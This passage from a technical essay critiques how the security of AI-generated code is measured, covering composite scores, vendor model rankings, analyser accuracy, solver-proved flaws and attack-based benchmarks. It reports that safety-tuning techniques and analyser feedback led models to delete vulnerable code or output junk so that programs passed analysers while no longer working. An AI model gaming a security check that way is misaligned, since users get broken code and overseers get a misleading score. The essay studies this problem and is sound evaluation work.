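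Two problems weaken that correlation as support for CSRM. Both quantities are divided by lines of code, which could produce some of the correlation. The security measure is also based on alerts, so the result shows that code with one kind of warning tends to have the other kind, but not that attackers can exploit it.

In a follow-up, Siavvas and others tested whether debt indicators could identify individual classes with actual vulnerabilities. They used a balanced set of vulnerable and clean classes from OWASP Benchmark, a collection of test code. A balanced set makes a predictor look more useful than it would be on mature software, where fewer classes are vulnerable. Suppose a smell-based test correctly labels 80% of vulnerable classes and 80% of clean ones. If half of all classes are vulnerable, 80% of the classes it flags are vulnerable. If only 2% are vulnerable, that falls to about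 8%. Generated code may be closer to the balanced case, since CSET found bugs in almost half of the generated snippets it tested.

The size problem has a simple consequence for CSRM. Suppose that smells do nothing except grow with length, at *k* smells per line, so that *C* = *kL*. The score is then

*S* = 100 × (*W* + *kL*) / *L* = 100 × *W*/*L* + 100*k*

The smells add the same constant to every program and have no effect on the ranking. In practice, the number of smells per line would vary by chance, and that variation would affect the score. Smells are therefore worth including only if their density provides information about security that the weakness count doesn't. The studies of complexity and technical debt make that plausible, but they don't establish it for a sum in which every smell counts as one.

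### An earlier composite

Three years before CSRM, *A hierarchical model for quantifying software security based on static analysis alerts* (Siavvas, Kehagias and colleagues, 2021) presented the Security Assessment Model, which combines security-relevant alerts with software metrics of code structure. The model follows ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard on software quality, and uses thresholds and weights to turn these inputs, level by level, into one security score.

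A threshold turns a raw measurement into a grade by fixing what counts as good or bad, and a weight determines how much that grade affects the overall score. Suppose a model of this type grades programs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and gives injection alerts a weight of 0.8 and complexity a weight of 0.2. A program with grades of 0.5 for injection and 1 for complexity scores 0.6. With those grades swapped, it scores 0.9.

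In the model's supporting material, the researchers criticise earlier security models for being hard to automate, or for relying on subjective parameters with little testing on real data. The second criticism also applies to CSRM, whose equal weights were chosen without data.

To evaluate their full model, Siavvas and colleagues also built a version without the software metrics. They provide that version on *Security Models (Main Models for Java programs)*. This check is sensible for any composite, because an ingredient is unnecessary if the model identifies vulnerable programs equally well without it. Mohsin and colleagues could have run a similar test by calculating their scores with and without smells and comparing both with successful attacks.

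Another option is to learn the weights from data. Pereira, Campos and Vieira (2021), in *Machine Learning to Combine Static Analysis Alerts with Software Metrics*, trained models to detect vulnerabilities from both alerts and metrics. Such a model can learn to ignore a metric that doesn't help, whereas a sum with fixed weights always counts it. But the model needs examples of code whose vulnerabilities are already known, and what it learns from them may not apply to other code. Thresholds may not transfer either, since a level of complexity that is normal for a mature Java library might be alarming in a 40-line answer to a prompt.

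### What carries over to generated code

The studies of human-written software compare modules that do different jobs. A 1,000-line class in KOffice is longer than a 100-line class mainly because it does more. Two answers to the same prompt do the same job, so an exponent from KOffice doesn't describe the difference between them, and researchers can't use it to correct CSRM scores.

Most generated programs in these experiments are also short and self-contained. Syer and colleagues found that the median class in the KOffice programs had between 102 and 513 lines; `find_orders` has nine. A lone function has few connections to other modules, so the explanation based on connection errors applies less well to it, though flaws in set-up code could have the same effect in a short web application.

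The lack of a maintenance history has both an advantage and a drawback. Defects in human-written software are found through testing and use, and Basili and Perricone suggested that large modules might seem cleaner because testers had missed more of their faults. An analyser scans every line of a generated program, so it avoids that bias. But a new program also has no fault reports from users, which record actual failures.

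A single model also writes more uniformly than 14 programmers. This removes one complication found in human-written software, where teams may give large modules to their best people or take more care over them. But a model that habitually builds queries by joining strings will repeat the same flaw wherever a task involves a database. Fifty findings may then reflect one habit, and their number depends mostly on how many database tasks the researchers chose.

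Generated code has a big advantage for this kind of research because a researcher can ask a model for a hundred answers to one prompt and check whether the longer ones have more flaws. Nobody could have had the KOffice developers write the same class that many times.

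## Comparisons of models by static analysis on the same tasks

Giving several models the same prompts and scanning all the answers with the same tool avoids many of the problems with data on human-written software. Sonar, which sells the static analyser SonarQube, has produced a large series of such comparisons. Its staff consistently conclude that generated code needs scanning, which is in the company's commercial interest. But they have less obvious reason to favour one model over another, and they publish enough counts for anyone to recalculate the rankings.

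### Opposite rankings from the same counts

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models write one Java program for each of 4,442 tasks. SonarQube checked the programs against its default set of about 550 rules. SonarQube sorts its findings, called "issues", into bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells. A vulnerability here is an alert from the tool and may not be a real flaw.

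| Model | Lines | Issues | Issues per KLOC | Vulnerabilities | Smells | CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 370,816 | 7,225 | 19.48 | 141 | 6,661 | 1.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 288,126 | 6,576 | 22.82 | 116 | 6,108 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4o | 209,994 | 5,476 | 26.08 | 112 | 4,958 | 2.41 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 196,927 | 5,159 | 26.20 | 123 | 4,638 | 2.42 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 120,288 | 3,903 | 32.45 | 67 | 3,589 | 3.04 |

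The last column applies Mohsin and colleagues' formula to Sonar's vulnerabilities and smells, leaving out the bugs. Sonar doesn't calculate CSRM itself.

Ranking the five models by total issues gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by issues per line. OpenCoder-8B, a small open model, produced the fewest issues but the most per line. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most issues but the fewest per line, because it wrote 3.1 times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B with only 1.9 times as many issues.

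Which order is fairer depends on what the extra lines do. Sonnet 4 wrote about 83 lines per task and OpenCoder about 27. Sonar's *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025) attributes the length of Sonnet 4's code to safeguards, error handling and advanced features, and warns that a concise model may leave out safeguards. Sonar didn't measure how much of the extra code was useful and how much was unrequested.

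The ranking depends on the denominator. Dividing issues by the number of functions keeps Sonnet 4 first and OpenCoder last, but moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from second to fourth because its functions are longer than those of GPT-4o and Llama.

Sabra and colleagues say they didn't aim to rank the models, and they interpret the densities as different profiles, not a quality ranking. That is sensible, but a composite score like CSRM is useful for comparing models only if its ranking of them is meaningful.

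### A security score made of smells

Code smells make up 90% to 93% of each model's issues, and vulnerabilities about 2%, so CSRM changes little with the number of vulnerabilities. If Sonnet 4 had twice as many vulnerabilities, 282 instead of 141, its score would rise 2%, from 1.83 to 1.87. With nine times as many, it would still have the best score of the five models.

Sonar's own severity ratings show that equal weights fit these findings poorly. In every model's code, more than half of the vulnerabilities are rated "blocker", the highest severity, compared with at most 0.33% of the code smells.

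The smells that separate the models are also among the least relevant to security. SonarQube's rules for dead, unused and redundant code, such as the leftover `limit` in `find_orders`, account for 43% of OpenCoder's smells and 15% of Sonnet 4's. OpenCoder has 661 alerts from a single rule about empty classes, which are of very little use to an attacker. The table below recalculates CSRM without this group of rules. It also shows the effect of counting comments as lines, since SonarQube's figures exclude them and the definition by Mohsin and colleagues does not specify whether to include them.

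| Model | CSRM | Counting comments as lines | Without unused and redundant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o | 2.41 | 2.31 | 1.79 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.42 | 2.24 | 1.60 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 3.04 | 2.74 | 1.76 |

Most of the spread between models disappears when unused code is excluded from the score. OpenCoder moves from last to third and Llama from fourth to second. Unused code therefore accounts for most of the large gap between OpenCoder and the other models in the original score.

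Comments matter less, but counting them still makes GPT-4o and Llama swap places, even though comments don't affect what the programs do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes many comments (16% of its code and comment lines), and counting them cuts Sonnet 4's lead over it from 18% to 4%.

### Issues per passing task

Sabra and colleagues also report 2.11 "issues per passing task" for Sonnet 4 and 1.45 for OpenCoder. The term sounds like the number of issues in a working program.

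The figure of 2.11 issues per passing task relies on an estimate of how many tasks passed. Sonnet 4 passed 77.04% of the tasks that had tests. Applying that rate to all 4,442 tasks gives 3,422 passing tasks, and dividing 7,225 issues by 3,422 gives 2.11. But only 543 tasks, or 12%, had tests, according to the figures in Sonar's 2025 report. These came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of programming exercises. The other 3,899 tasks came from ComplexCodeEval, a benchmark of more complex code, and the programs written for them were not tested.

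There is little reason to expect the same pass rate on both. Sonnet 4's rate differed even between the two tested collections, at 96% on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP.

The numerator is a problem too, because it includes the issues in programs that failed. The study reports that OpenCoder averaged 1.45 issues for every task it completed successfully, but the calculation doesn't separate successful programs from the rest. A model's figure therefore rises when it fails more tests, even if its code contains no more issues. This changes the order of two models, since GPT-4o has more issues than Llama per task (1.23 against 1.16) but fewer per "passing" task (1.77 against 1.89).

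The choice of measure also affects one of the study's main conclusions, that a model's pass rate has no direct correlation with the quality of its code. Across the five models, the pass rate has a correlation of about +0.8 with issues per passing task and −0.9 with issues per KLOC, so more capable models look worse by the first measure and better by the second. Five models are too few to establish either pattern, but the conclusion that there is no correlation does not fit these figures well.

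A better comparison would test every program and count issues only in the ones that pass. This takes a lot of work, but it is possible. Kharma, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*, had five models attempt 200 tasks in four languages and wrote ten custom test cases for each of the 4,000 resulting files. Each file needed its own tests because the models gave their functions different names and parameters.

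### Which gaps are larger than chance

Each model would have had a somewhat different number of vulnerabilities if Sonar had chosen 4,442 other tasks of the same kind. If vulnerabilities occur independently, a count of *N* typically varies by about √*N*, and the gap between two counts *A* and *B* by about √(*A* + *B*). Chance can easily produce a gap smaller than 2√(*A* + *B*).

| Models | Vulnerabilities | Gap | Typical chance variation |
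|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B | 112 and 123 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 and 141 | 25 | 16 |
| OpenCoder-8B and GPT-4o | 67 and 112 | 45 | 13 |

Only OpenCoder's count clearly differs from the others. The remaining four models are too close to rank by number of vulnerabilities.

Comparing densities requires a slightly different test. The code from OpenCoder and Sonnet 4 had 208 vulnerabilities in total, and OpenCoder wrote 24.5% of the lines. If both models had the same density, OpenCoder would be expected to have about 51 of the 208, give or take 6. It had 67, so its density is probably higher than Sonnet 4's.

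OpenCoder therefore has fewer vulnerabilities per task than Sonnet 4 but more per line, and both differences are larger than chance would usually produce. More data of this kind wouldn't settle which model is safer, because the answer depends on whether vulnerabilities are counted per task or per line.

The calculation assumes that vulnerabilities occur independently, which is optimistic. If they always came in pairs, the typical variation would be about 1.4 times as large. OpenCoder's lower count would still stand out, but its higher density could be due to chance. All five models answered the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could remove some of the noise, but the study gives only totals.

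Detecting small differences between models requires many vulnerabilities. A study needs roughly 300 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25% in density, assuming the models write similar amounts of code. Sonar's study found fewer than half that many for each of its five models. The 4,000 files that Kharma and colleagues collected contain 97,412 lines, or about 19,500 per model. At the densities in Sonar's study, that would be 7 to 12 vulnerabilities per model, which is far too few for a ranking. Some of their tasks deliberately targeted security weaknesses, so the real numbers may be higher. Mohsin and colleagues had only 15 programs per tool.

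Adding smells makes the composite score look more precise because smell counts run into the thousands, but that precision applies only to the smells. Sonnet 4's count of 6,661 smells would typically vary by about 82 by chance. A variation of twice that size would exceed its total of 141 vulnerabilities, so chance differences in issues such as unused variables and clumsy string handling can change the score more than removing every vulnerability would.

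### Newer models

Sonar has repeated the comparison for newer models with almost the same set of Java tasks, adding GPT-5-minimal (GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting) to the original five. GPT-5-minimal wrote 490,010 lines, more than any of the others, with only 60 vulnerabilities. Its density of 0.12 vulnerabilities per KLOC is less than a third of Sonnet 4's. But it also had 25.28 code smells per KLOC, which gives it a CSRM of 2.54, worse than every model except OpenCoder.

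This case is stronger evidence against CSRM than the reversals between counts and densities. GPT-4o had 112 vulnerabilities in 209,994 lines, so GPT-5-minimal had fewer vulnerabilities per task and far fewer per line. CSRM still gives GPT-4o the better score, 2.41, solely because of the smells.

Later cohorts have the same imbalance. Sarkar's *New data on code quality* reports that code smells made up 92% to 96% of the issues for models including GPT-5.2 High, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 High wrote the most code (974,379 lines) and had the lowest density of blocker vulnerabilities, at 16 per million lines. Opus 4.5 had 44 per million lines in 639,465 lines. These densities imply about 16 and 28 blocker vulnerabilities, so GPT-5.2 High did better on both density and count, though the counts differ by only about a dozen.

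#### A regression that depends on the denominator

Sonar's *The intelligence paradox* reports that Opus 4.6 produced 55% more vulnerabilities per line of code than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 also wrote 11% fewer lines, so the total number of vulnerabilities rose less, by about 37%.

Sarkar, in *Claude Opus 4.7*, reports that blocker and critical vulnerabilities, the two most severe levels, rose from a combined 109 per MLOC in Opus 4.6 to 193 in Opus 4.7, and says that this is where the model regressed. But Opus 4.7 wrote 336,283 lines for the tasks, compared with 566,389 for Opus 4.6. Multiplying each density by the number of lines gives about 62 severe vulnerabilities for Opus 4.6 and 65 for Opus 4.7. The number per task hardly changed, and the density rose by 77% apparently because Opus 4.7 wrote much less harmless code. The two models also passed almost the same share of tests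 (82.55% and 82.52%), so there is no sign that the shorter programs did less.

#### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, Sarkar reports 75 vulnerabilities per million lines of code across ten independent runs, one of the lowest densities Sonar had measured. The page gives 703,324 lines, apparently the average for one run, which implies about 53 vulnerabilities per run. Sarkar calls the density consistent across runs but doesn't give the range. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they all use the same tasks, so they don't show how the model would do on others.

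A later evaluation, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, by Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar, gives GPT-5.5 a density of 68 instead of 75. The difference is only about five vulnerabilities, so a gap of 10% means little at these counts.

The evaluation mainly covers the two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The table below compares them with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Lines | Vulnerabilities per MLOC | Vulnerabilities | Smells per KLOC | CSRM |
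|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 702,720 | 68 | about 48 | 17.05 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750,198 | 197 | about 148 | 17.60 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 617,132 | 203 | about 125 | 23.31 | 2.35 |
| Opus 4.8 | 391,456 | 314 | 123 | 16.76 | 1.71 |
| Opus 5 | 916,813 | 251 | 230 | 19.69 | 1.99 |

Sol's code has almost three times as many vulnerabilities per line as GPT-5.5's, but its CSRM is only 4% higher, and most of that difference comes from smells. Sol and Terra have nearly the same number of vulnerabilities per line, yet Terra's CSRM is 32% higher. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have the same CSRM to two decimal places, although Opus 4.8 has more than four times as many vulnerabilities per line.

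Sol's code had fewer blocker vulnerabilities than GPT-5.5's (9 per MLOC, down from 18) but more critical ones (125, up from 20). Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar present the halving of blockers as a change in the shape of the risk, but the count fell only from about 13 to about 7, which could easily be luck. The rise in critical vulnerabilities, from about 14 to 94, is too large to put down to luck. Even if both differences are real, a blocker would have to count as much as about twelve critical vulnerabilities for the fall in blockers to offset the rise in critical ones.

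#### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Sonar's 2026 comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the clearest example of how much output length can matter. Opus 5 wrote 2.3 times as much code as Opus 4.8 for the same 4,441 tasks. Its vulnerability density was 20% lower, but its code had 87% more vulnerabilities in total and its CSRM was 17% higher.

The rise in the number of vulnerabilities, from 123 to 230, is far larger than chance would explain. The fall in density is barely distinguishable from chance if vulnerabilities are independent, and probably isn't distinguishable if they cluster. The CSRM score rose because Opus 5 had more smells per line, particularly in how it handles collections of data, and not because of the additional vulnerabilities.

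The most severe vulnerabilities, called blockers, fell from 77 to 19 per MLOC, or from about 30 to 17 in total. Vulnerabilities at the next level, "high", rose from about 59 to 179 in total. A developer who cares only about the worst category might reasonably prefer Opus 5, especially since it also passed more tests (88.6%, up from 82.9%).

Sonar explains the problem with its own density figures. It says that if Opus 5 writes 2.3 times as much code for the same task, that wordiness should itself count in judging the code's quality, and "dividing by it flatters the result". It also warns against using the larger count to argue that the new model writes worse code line by line. A team that planned its reviews from the lower density of vulnerabilities would have far too few reviewers, since the total number of issues went up 2.7 times.

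### The same functions written by people

Sonar's studies have no human baseline, so they can't show whether a model's code is better or worse than a programmer's. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares the two, using 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from public GitHub projects. Three models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote their own versions from the short descriptions the original programmers had left in the code.

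The security analyser Semgrep searched for weaknesses with CWE numbers. Pylint (for Python) and PMD (for Java) searched for general defects, many of which are smells such as unused arguments. Cotroneo and colleagues report the two kinds of finding separately. The last column here adds them together, as CSRM does with weaknesses and smells.

| Language and author | CWE findings | Defects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
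| Python, human | 25,678 | 429,247 | 454,925 |
| Python, ChatGPT | 40,035 | 185,110 | 225,145 |
| Python, DeepSeek | 39,982 | 319,643 | 359,625 |
| Python, Qwen | 34,250 | 574,916 | 609,166 |
| Java, human | 11,677 | 202,129 | 213,806 |
| Java, ChatGPT | 29,807 | 161,056 | 190,863 |
| Java, DeepSeek | 76,678 | 242,437 | 319,115 |
| Java, Qwen | 21,301 | 123,180 | 144,481 |

The human code has the fewest CWE findings in both languages, but the sum ranks it third in both. In Python, ChatGPT's code looks about twice as good as the human code when judged by the sum, even though ChatGPT's code has 56% more security findings. Dividing by lines of code would improve the human code's relative score somewhat, because the models' functions were 6.75 lines shorter on average.

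Almost half of the human Python defects (202,259) come from one rule, which flags the use of object members whose names start with an underscore. Python programmers conventionally treat these members as private, but Cotroneo and colleagues note that using them is common in open-source projects and often intentional. Without this stylistic rule, the human sum falls to about 253,000 and ChatGPT's to about 218,000, which removes most of the apparent difference between them.

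With counts this large, almost any gap is bigger than chance would produce, but its size can depend on the unit. In Python, Qwen has 33% more CWE findings than the human authors but only 3% more functions with at least one finding (16,316 against 15,835), because its flawed functions have more findings each. Its code therefore looks much less secure than the human code by the first measure and only slightly less secure by the second.

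Empty answers also distort the comparison, because they contain no code to flag. In Python, DeepSeek returned nothing for 19,612 of the functions. Its total of 39,982 CWE findings was close to ChatGPT's 40,035, but it had about 15.1 findings per hundred functions it wrote, compared with 14.0 for ChatGPT across the whole set.

The study is good evidence that these three models produced more security alerts than people on the same functions, but weaker evidence about why. The human functions came from a collection that favours popular projects, where other programmers may have reviewed them, and the people who wrote them could see the rest of the program. The models had only a description and, for DeepSeek and Qwen, the function's first line. ChatGPT's answers date from April 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

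### Rates on tasks that invite flaws

The security company Veracode avoids the problem of code length by reporting the share of tasks in which a model's code is free of a particular flaw. It tests for SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. The prompts don't mention security.

*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place among 18 models in Veracode's October 2026 results, with 73%. The average had risen from 56% in July to 62%. Nearly all of that gain came from log injection, as the rates for SQL injection and cryptography barely moved and the rate for cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%.

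These differences between flaws mean that a model's overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The average would be about 86% if Veracode tested only SQL injection and cryptography, and 18% if it tested only cross-site scripting. Vonk also points out that neither Veracode's blog post nor its press release gives the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, a score of 73% would have a margin of error of about nine points, so several models could be tied for first place.

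Veracode and Sonar both tested GPT-5.5. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that the model led Veracode's summer 2026 table with 68%, so about a third of its programs had the flaw being tested for. Sonar found about 53 vulnerabilities in the model's 4,444 programs, which puts the share of vulnerable programs at 1.2% at most. The absolute figures can't be compared, because Veracode picks tasks where a particular mistake is likely, while most of Sonar's tasks are ordinary programming problems. Even so, both companies rated GPT-5.5 among the most secure models they had tested at the time. CSRM gives GPT-5.5 the same score as Opus 4.8, so it would not have shown this agreement.

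## Checks of analyser counts against proofs, attacks and functional tests

Sonar and Veracode both count what an analyser reports, which can differ from the number of real flaws in two ways:

findings = *N* × *d* + *a*

Here *N* is the number of real flaws, *d* is the share of them that the analyser reports (the detection rate), and *a* is the number of false alarms. Both *d* and *a* can depend on how a model writes code, so missed flaws and false alarms can change how models rank. They would rarely do so if *d* and *a* were the same for every model.

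Suppose two models each complete the same 200 database tasks. Model G writes 40 injectable queries and passes them directly to `cursor.execute`, and the analyser detects 75% of them. Model H writes 80 but passes them through a helper function, and the analyser detects 25%.

| Model | Real flaws | Detection rate | Flaws reported | False alarms | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 40 | 75% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
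| H | 80 | 25% | 20 | 5 | 25 |

H has twice as many flaws as G but looks safer. If false alarms are equal, this happens whenever the analyser's detection rate for G is more than twice its rate for H.

Broken code can also lower the detection rate. In *LLM-CSEC*, the analyser CodeQL could process only the C and C++ files that compiled, so a model whose code often failed to compile would have fewer findings.

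The count also depends on which analyser is used. *Security of LLM-generated Code* set out to test for MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, but CodeQL covered only some of them. When *PurpCode* (2025) compared two analysers on generated code, Amazon's CodeGuru identified 11 of 25 critical CWE types and CodeQL identified 4. A model that tends to introduce weaknesses the analyser doesn't detect will appear more secure than it is.

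### Analysers compared with human reviewers

An analyser's recall is the share of real flaws that it reports (*d* in the formula), and its precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, measured both on 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, each designed to provoke one type of weakness. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second checked one program per task. The two agreed closely, and found 39% of the programs vulnerable.

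| Analyser | Recall | Precision | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 20% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 40% |

Semgrep missed about 200 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 200 secure ones. These errors happened to cancel out, so the share of programs it flagged, 40%, was close to the reviewers' 39%.

Semgrep's errors wouldn't cancel out for a safer model. Semgrep flagged about 31% of the secure programs. If another model produced half as many vulnerable programs and Semgrep's error rates stayed the same, Semgrep would still flag about 36% of that model's programs. Halving the number of vulnerable programs would reduce the number flagged by only about a tenth.

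The study also reports that CodeQL's verdicts matched the reviewers' for 61% of the programs. Calling every program secure would have done equally well. (The published precision and recall imply a match of about 68%, so one of these figures is probably wrong.)

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) found similar problems with other models. For one version of Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. The researchers also inspected 44 programs from another model by hand and found that each of the three analysers had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Two language models used as reviewers had the opposite problem, with false positive rates of nearly 50%. One reported that a program leaked sensitive information through its logs, but the program didn't log anything.

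### Flaws confirmed by a solver

A solver can provide stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion. Z3, a widely used solver, searches for values that make a logical formula true. If the formula describes the conditions for a flaw, any values Z3 finds are an input that triggers the flaw.

A typical case is this line of C, which reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
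```

In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 4,294,967,296. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, then 4 × *n* should be 4,294,967,300 but comes out as 4. The program therefore reserves room for only one number and writes past the end of it when it tries to store over a billion numbers.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each, covering memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. They analysed the 3,500 programs with their own company's tool, COBALT, which finds suspicious patterns and passes some of them to Z3.

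| Model | Programs flagged by COBALT | Findings proved with Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.2% | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.0% | 136 |
| Mistral Large | 57.8% | 155 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4% | 147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.6% | 156 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 167 |

The average share of flagged programs was 55.8%, but that includes pattern matches that Z3 didn't confirm. Counting only the 1,055 findings that Z3 confirmed moves GPT-4.1 from third place to first and Claude Haiku from second to fourth. Even the gap of 31 findings between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o is only about twice the typical chance variation, so the order of the models in between means little.

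A proof also applies only to the formula, which may not match the program. COBALT lets *n* take any value, but a real program may limit it before this line. Most current desktop and server systems also do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the value above doesn't wrap around. Blain and Noiseux ran attacks on seven selected flaws, and six worked. The seventh, a path traversal, failed because Python itself blocked it.

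They compared COBALT with common analysers on an earlier set of 250 programs, in which Z3 had proved 90 findings. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 19 of the 250 programs, including 2 of the 90 with proven flaws. In both cases Semgrep had flagged a risky text-copying function but missed the overflow. CodeQL detected none of the 90. Cppcheck and Clang Static Analyzer, both built for C, found nothing in the 87 C programs.

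That 2% detection rate is far below Semgrep's 54% in the GPT-4o study, mainly because the flaws are different. Many of the proven flaws are unchecked multiplications, which CodeQL reports only if it can trace the number back to an untrusted source or match the code to a known unsafe pattern. This rule misses real overflows in code fragments that have no caller, but it also avoids flagging every multiplication. Code from a model that writes a lot of C could therefore contain many more flaws than the analyser reports.

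The models did better when reviewing their own code, identifying 70 of 89 programs with proven flaws as vulnerable. But all 89 were vulnerable, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have had a perfect score.

### "Secure" code that does nothing

An analyser can also correctly report no vulnerabilities in a program that is useless. Dai and colleagues tested four techniques for making models write safer code. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model, CodeGuard+ changes how the model chooses each token, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt using an analyser's findings. The study measured security and functionality on the same programs, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly measured them on separate sets of tasks.

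In one task, the model had to create a number of text files in a given folder and write a random digit in each. DeepSeek-Coder's program worked, but it didn't check the folder name, so an attacker could use path traversal to make it write elsewhere. With CodeGuard+, the model returned little more than the imports and the function's first line, which removed both the vulnerability and the code that created the files.

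This was common. The researchers examined 183 cases in which a technique had turned DeepSeek-Coder's working code into code that passed the analysers but no longer worked.

| Technique | Cases | Vulnerable code removed | Junk output | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% | 9% | 0% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% | 6% | 13% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% | 0% | 8% |

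The remaining cases had missing imports, other errors or vulnerabilities that the analysers had missed. In total, the techniques had simply removed the vulnerable code in 143 of the 183 cases. The junk included the word "task" repeated.

All of this improves a score based only on findings, such as CSRM. Testing functionality as well can reverse the result. On one set of tasks, PromSec made GPT-3.5's code look more secure, but the share of programs that worked and had no findings fell from 32% to 24%.

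The same thing can happen when a model sees the analyser's warnings as it writes. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing models these warnings. One method cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs that were flagged from 74% to 1.4%, but 52% of all the model's programs were then unflagged and broken.

On a set of web server tasks, the most frequent Semgrep warning was for servers that accept connections from any address. The tasks required this setting, and the models were instructed in the prompt to put the task first. The models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the servers unreachable.

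In all 12 comparisons on another set of tasks, guidance from an analyser significantly increased the share of programs that worked and had no warnings. The gain was significant in only 2 of them when a separate judge assessed security. Using a score as a target can therefore make it a worse measure of security, even among programs that work.

### Attacking the running program

The joint pass rate avoids rewarding broken code. It is the product of two shares:

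joint pass rate = share of programs that work × share of working programs that are secure

The most convincing security tests run the program and attack it. To test `find_orders` this way, a researcher would put it in a small web shop, create orders for two customers, and request one customer's orders with the product name `x' OR 'a'='a`. If the reply includes the other customer's orders, the program is insecure. This result doesn't depend on how long the code is or whether the query goes through a helper function.

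*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle. Each of its 392 tasks is to write one of 28 server applications, such as a calculator or a forum, in one of 14 web frameworks. The test system starts each generated application in an isolated container and sends it ordinary requests to check that it works. It then runs attacks written by security experts. Some attacks use only requests, while others inspect what the application has stored, for example to see whether it protects passwords properly.

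In the calculator task, a user sends a sum as text and the server returns the answer. The easiest solution in Python is to pass the text to `eval`, which runs it as code. This works for "2 + 2", but `eval` also runs any commands an attacker sends.

A successful attack proves that the application is insecure, so false alarms are rare, but when an attack fails, a different one might still have worked. The joint pass rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of applications that are both working and secure. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working applications (60%), but o3-mini had the highest joint pass rate (35%).

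BaxBench solutions that worked and resisted the attacks were on average 5.9% longer, measured in tokens, than working solutions to the same task by the same model that did not resist them. For the calculator task, the difference was 15.1%. So security checks lengthen code, but not nearly enough to explain why some models in Sonar's data write three times as much as others.

### Tests taken from real repairs

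*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task starts from a vulnerability that a programmer introduced and somebody later fixed. The researchers take the version before the fix, delete the whole feature, and ask a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) to write it again. The request describes what the feature should do without mentioning the vulnerability.

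The project's existing tests check whether the new code works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether it is secure. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirm that the old, vulnerable code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and that the fixed code passes both.

One task is to write a password-checking function in Django, a web framework. Claude Sonnet 4, using the agent framework SWE-agent, wrote a version that worked but returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The secure version does extra work in that case so that every reply takes about the same time. Without this delay, an attacker can time the replies to find out which usernames exist. An analyser seems very unlikely to find this flaw, because no line of the code looks dangerous.

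| Model, using SWE-agent | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher joint pass rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it completed three times as many tasks. Zhao and colleagues also compared the four models on only the tasks that all of them had completed, averaging over three agent frameworks. On these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with 30% of its solutions secure, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked last, with 18%. This is a fairer measure of how secure the models' code is, but Gemini completed at most 37 tasks in any one framework, so a few solutions could change the order.

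### Results from late 2026

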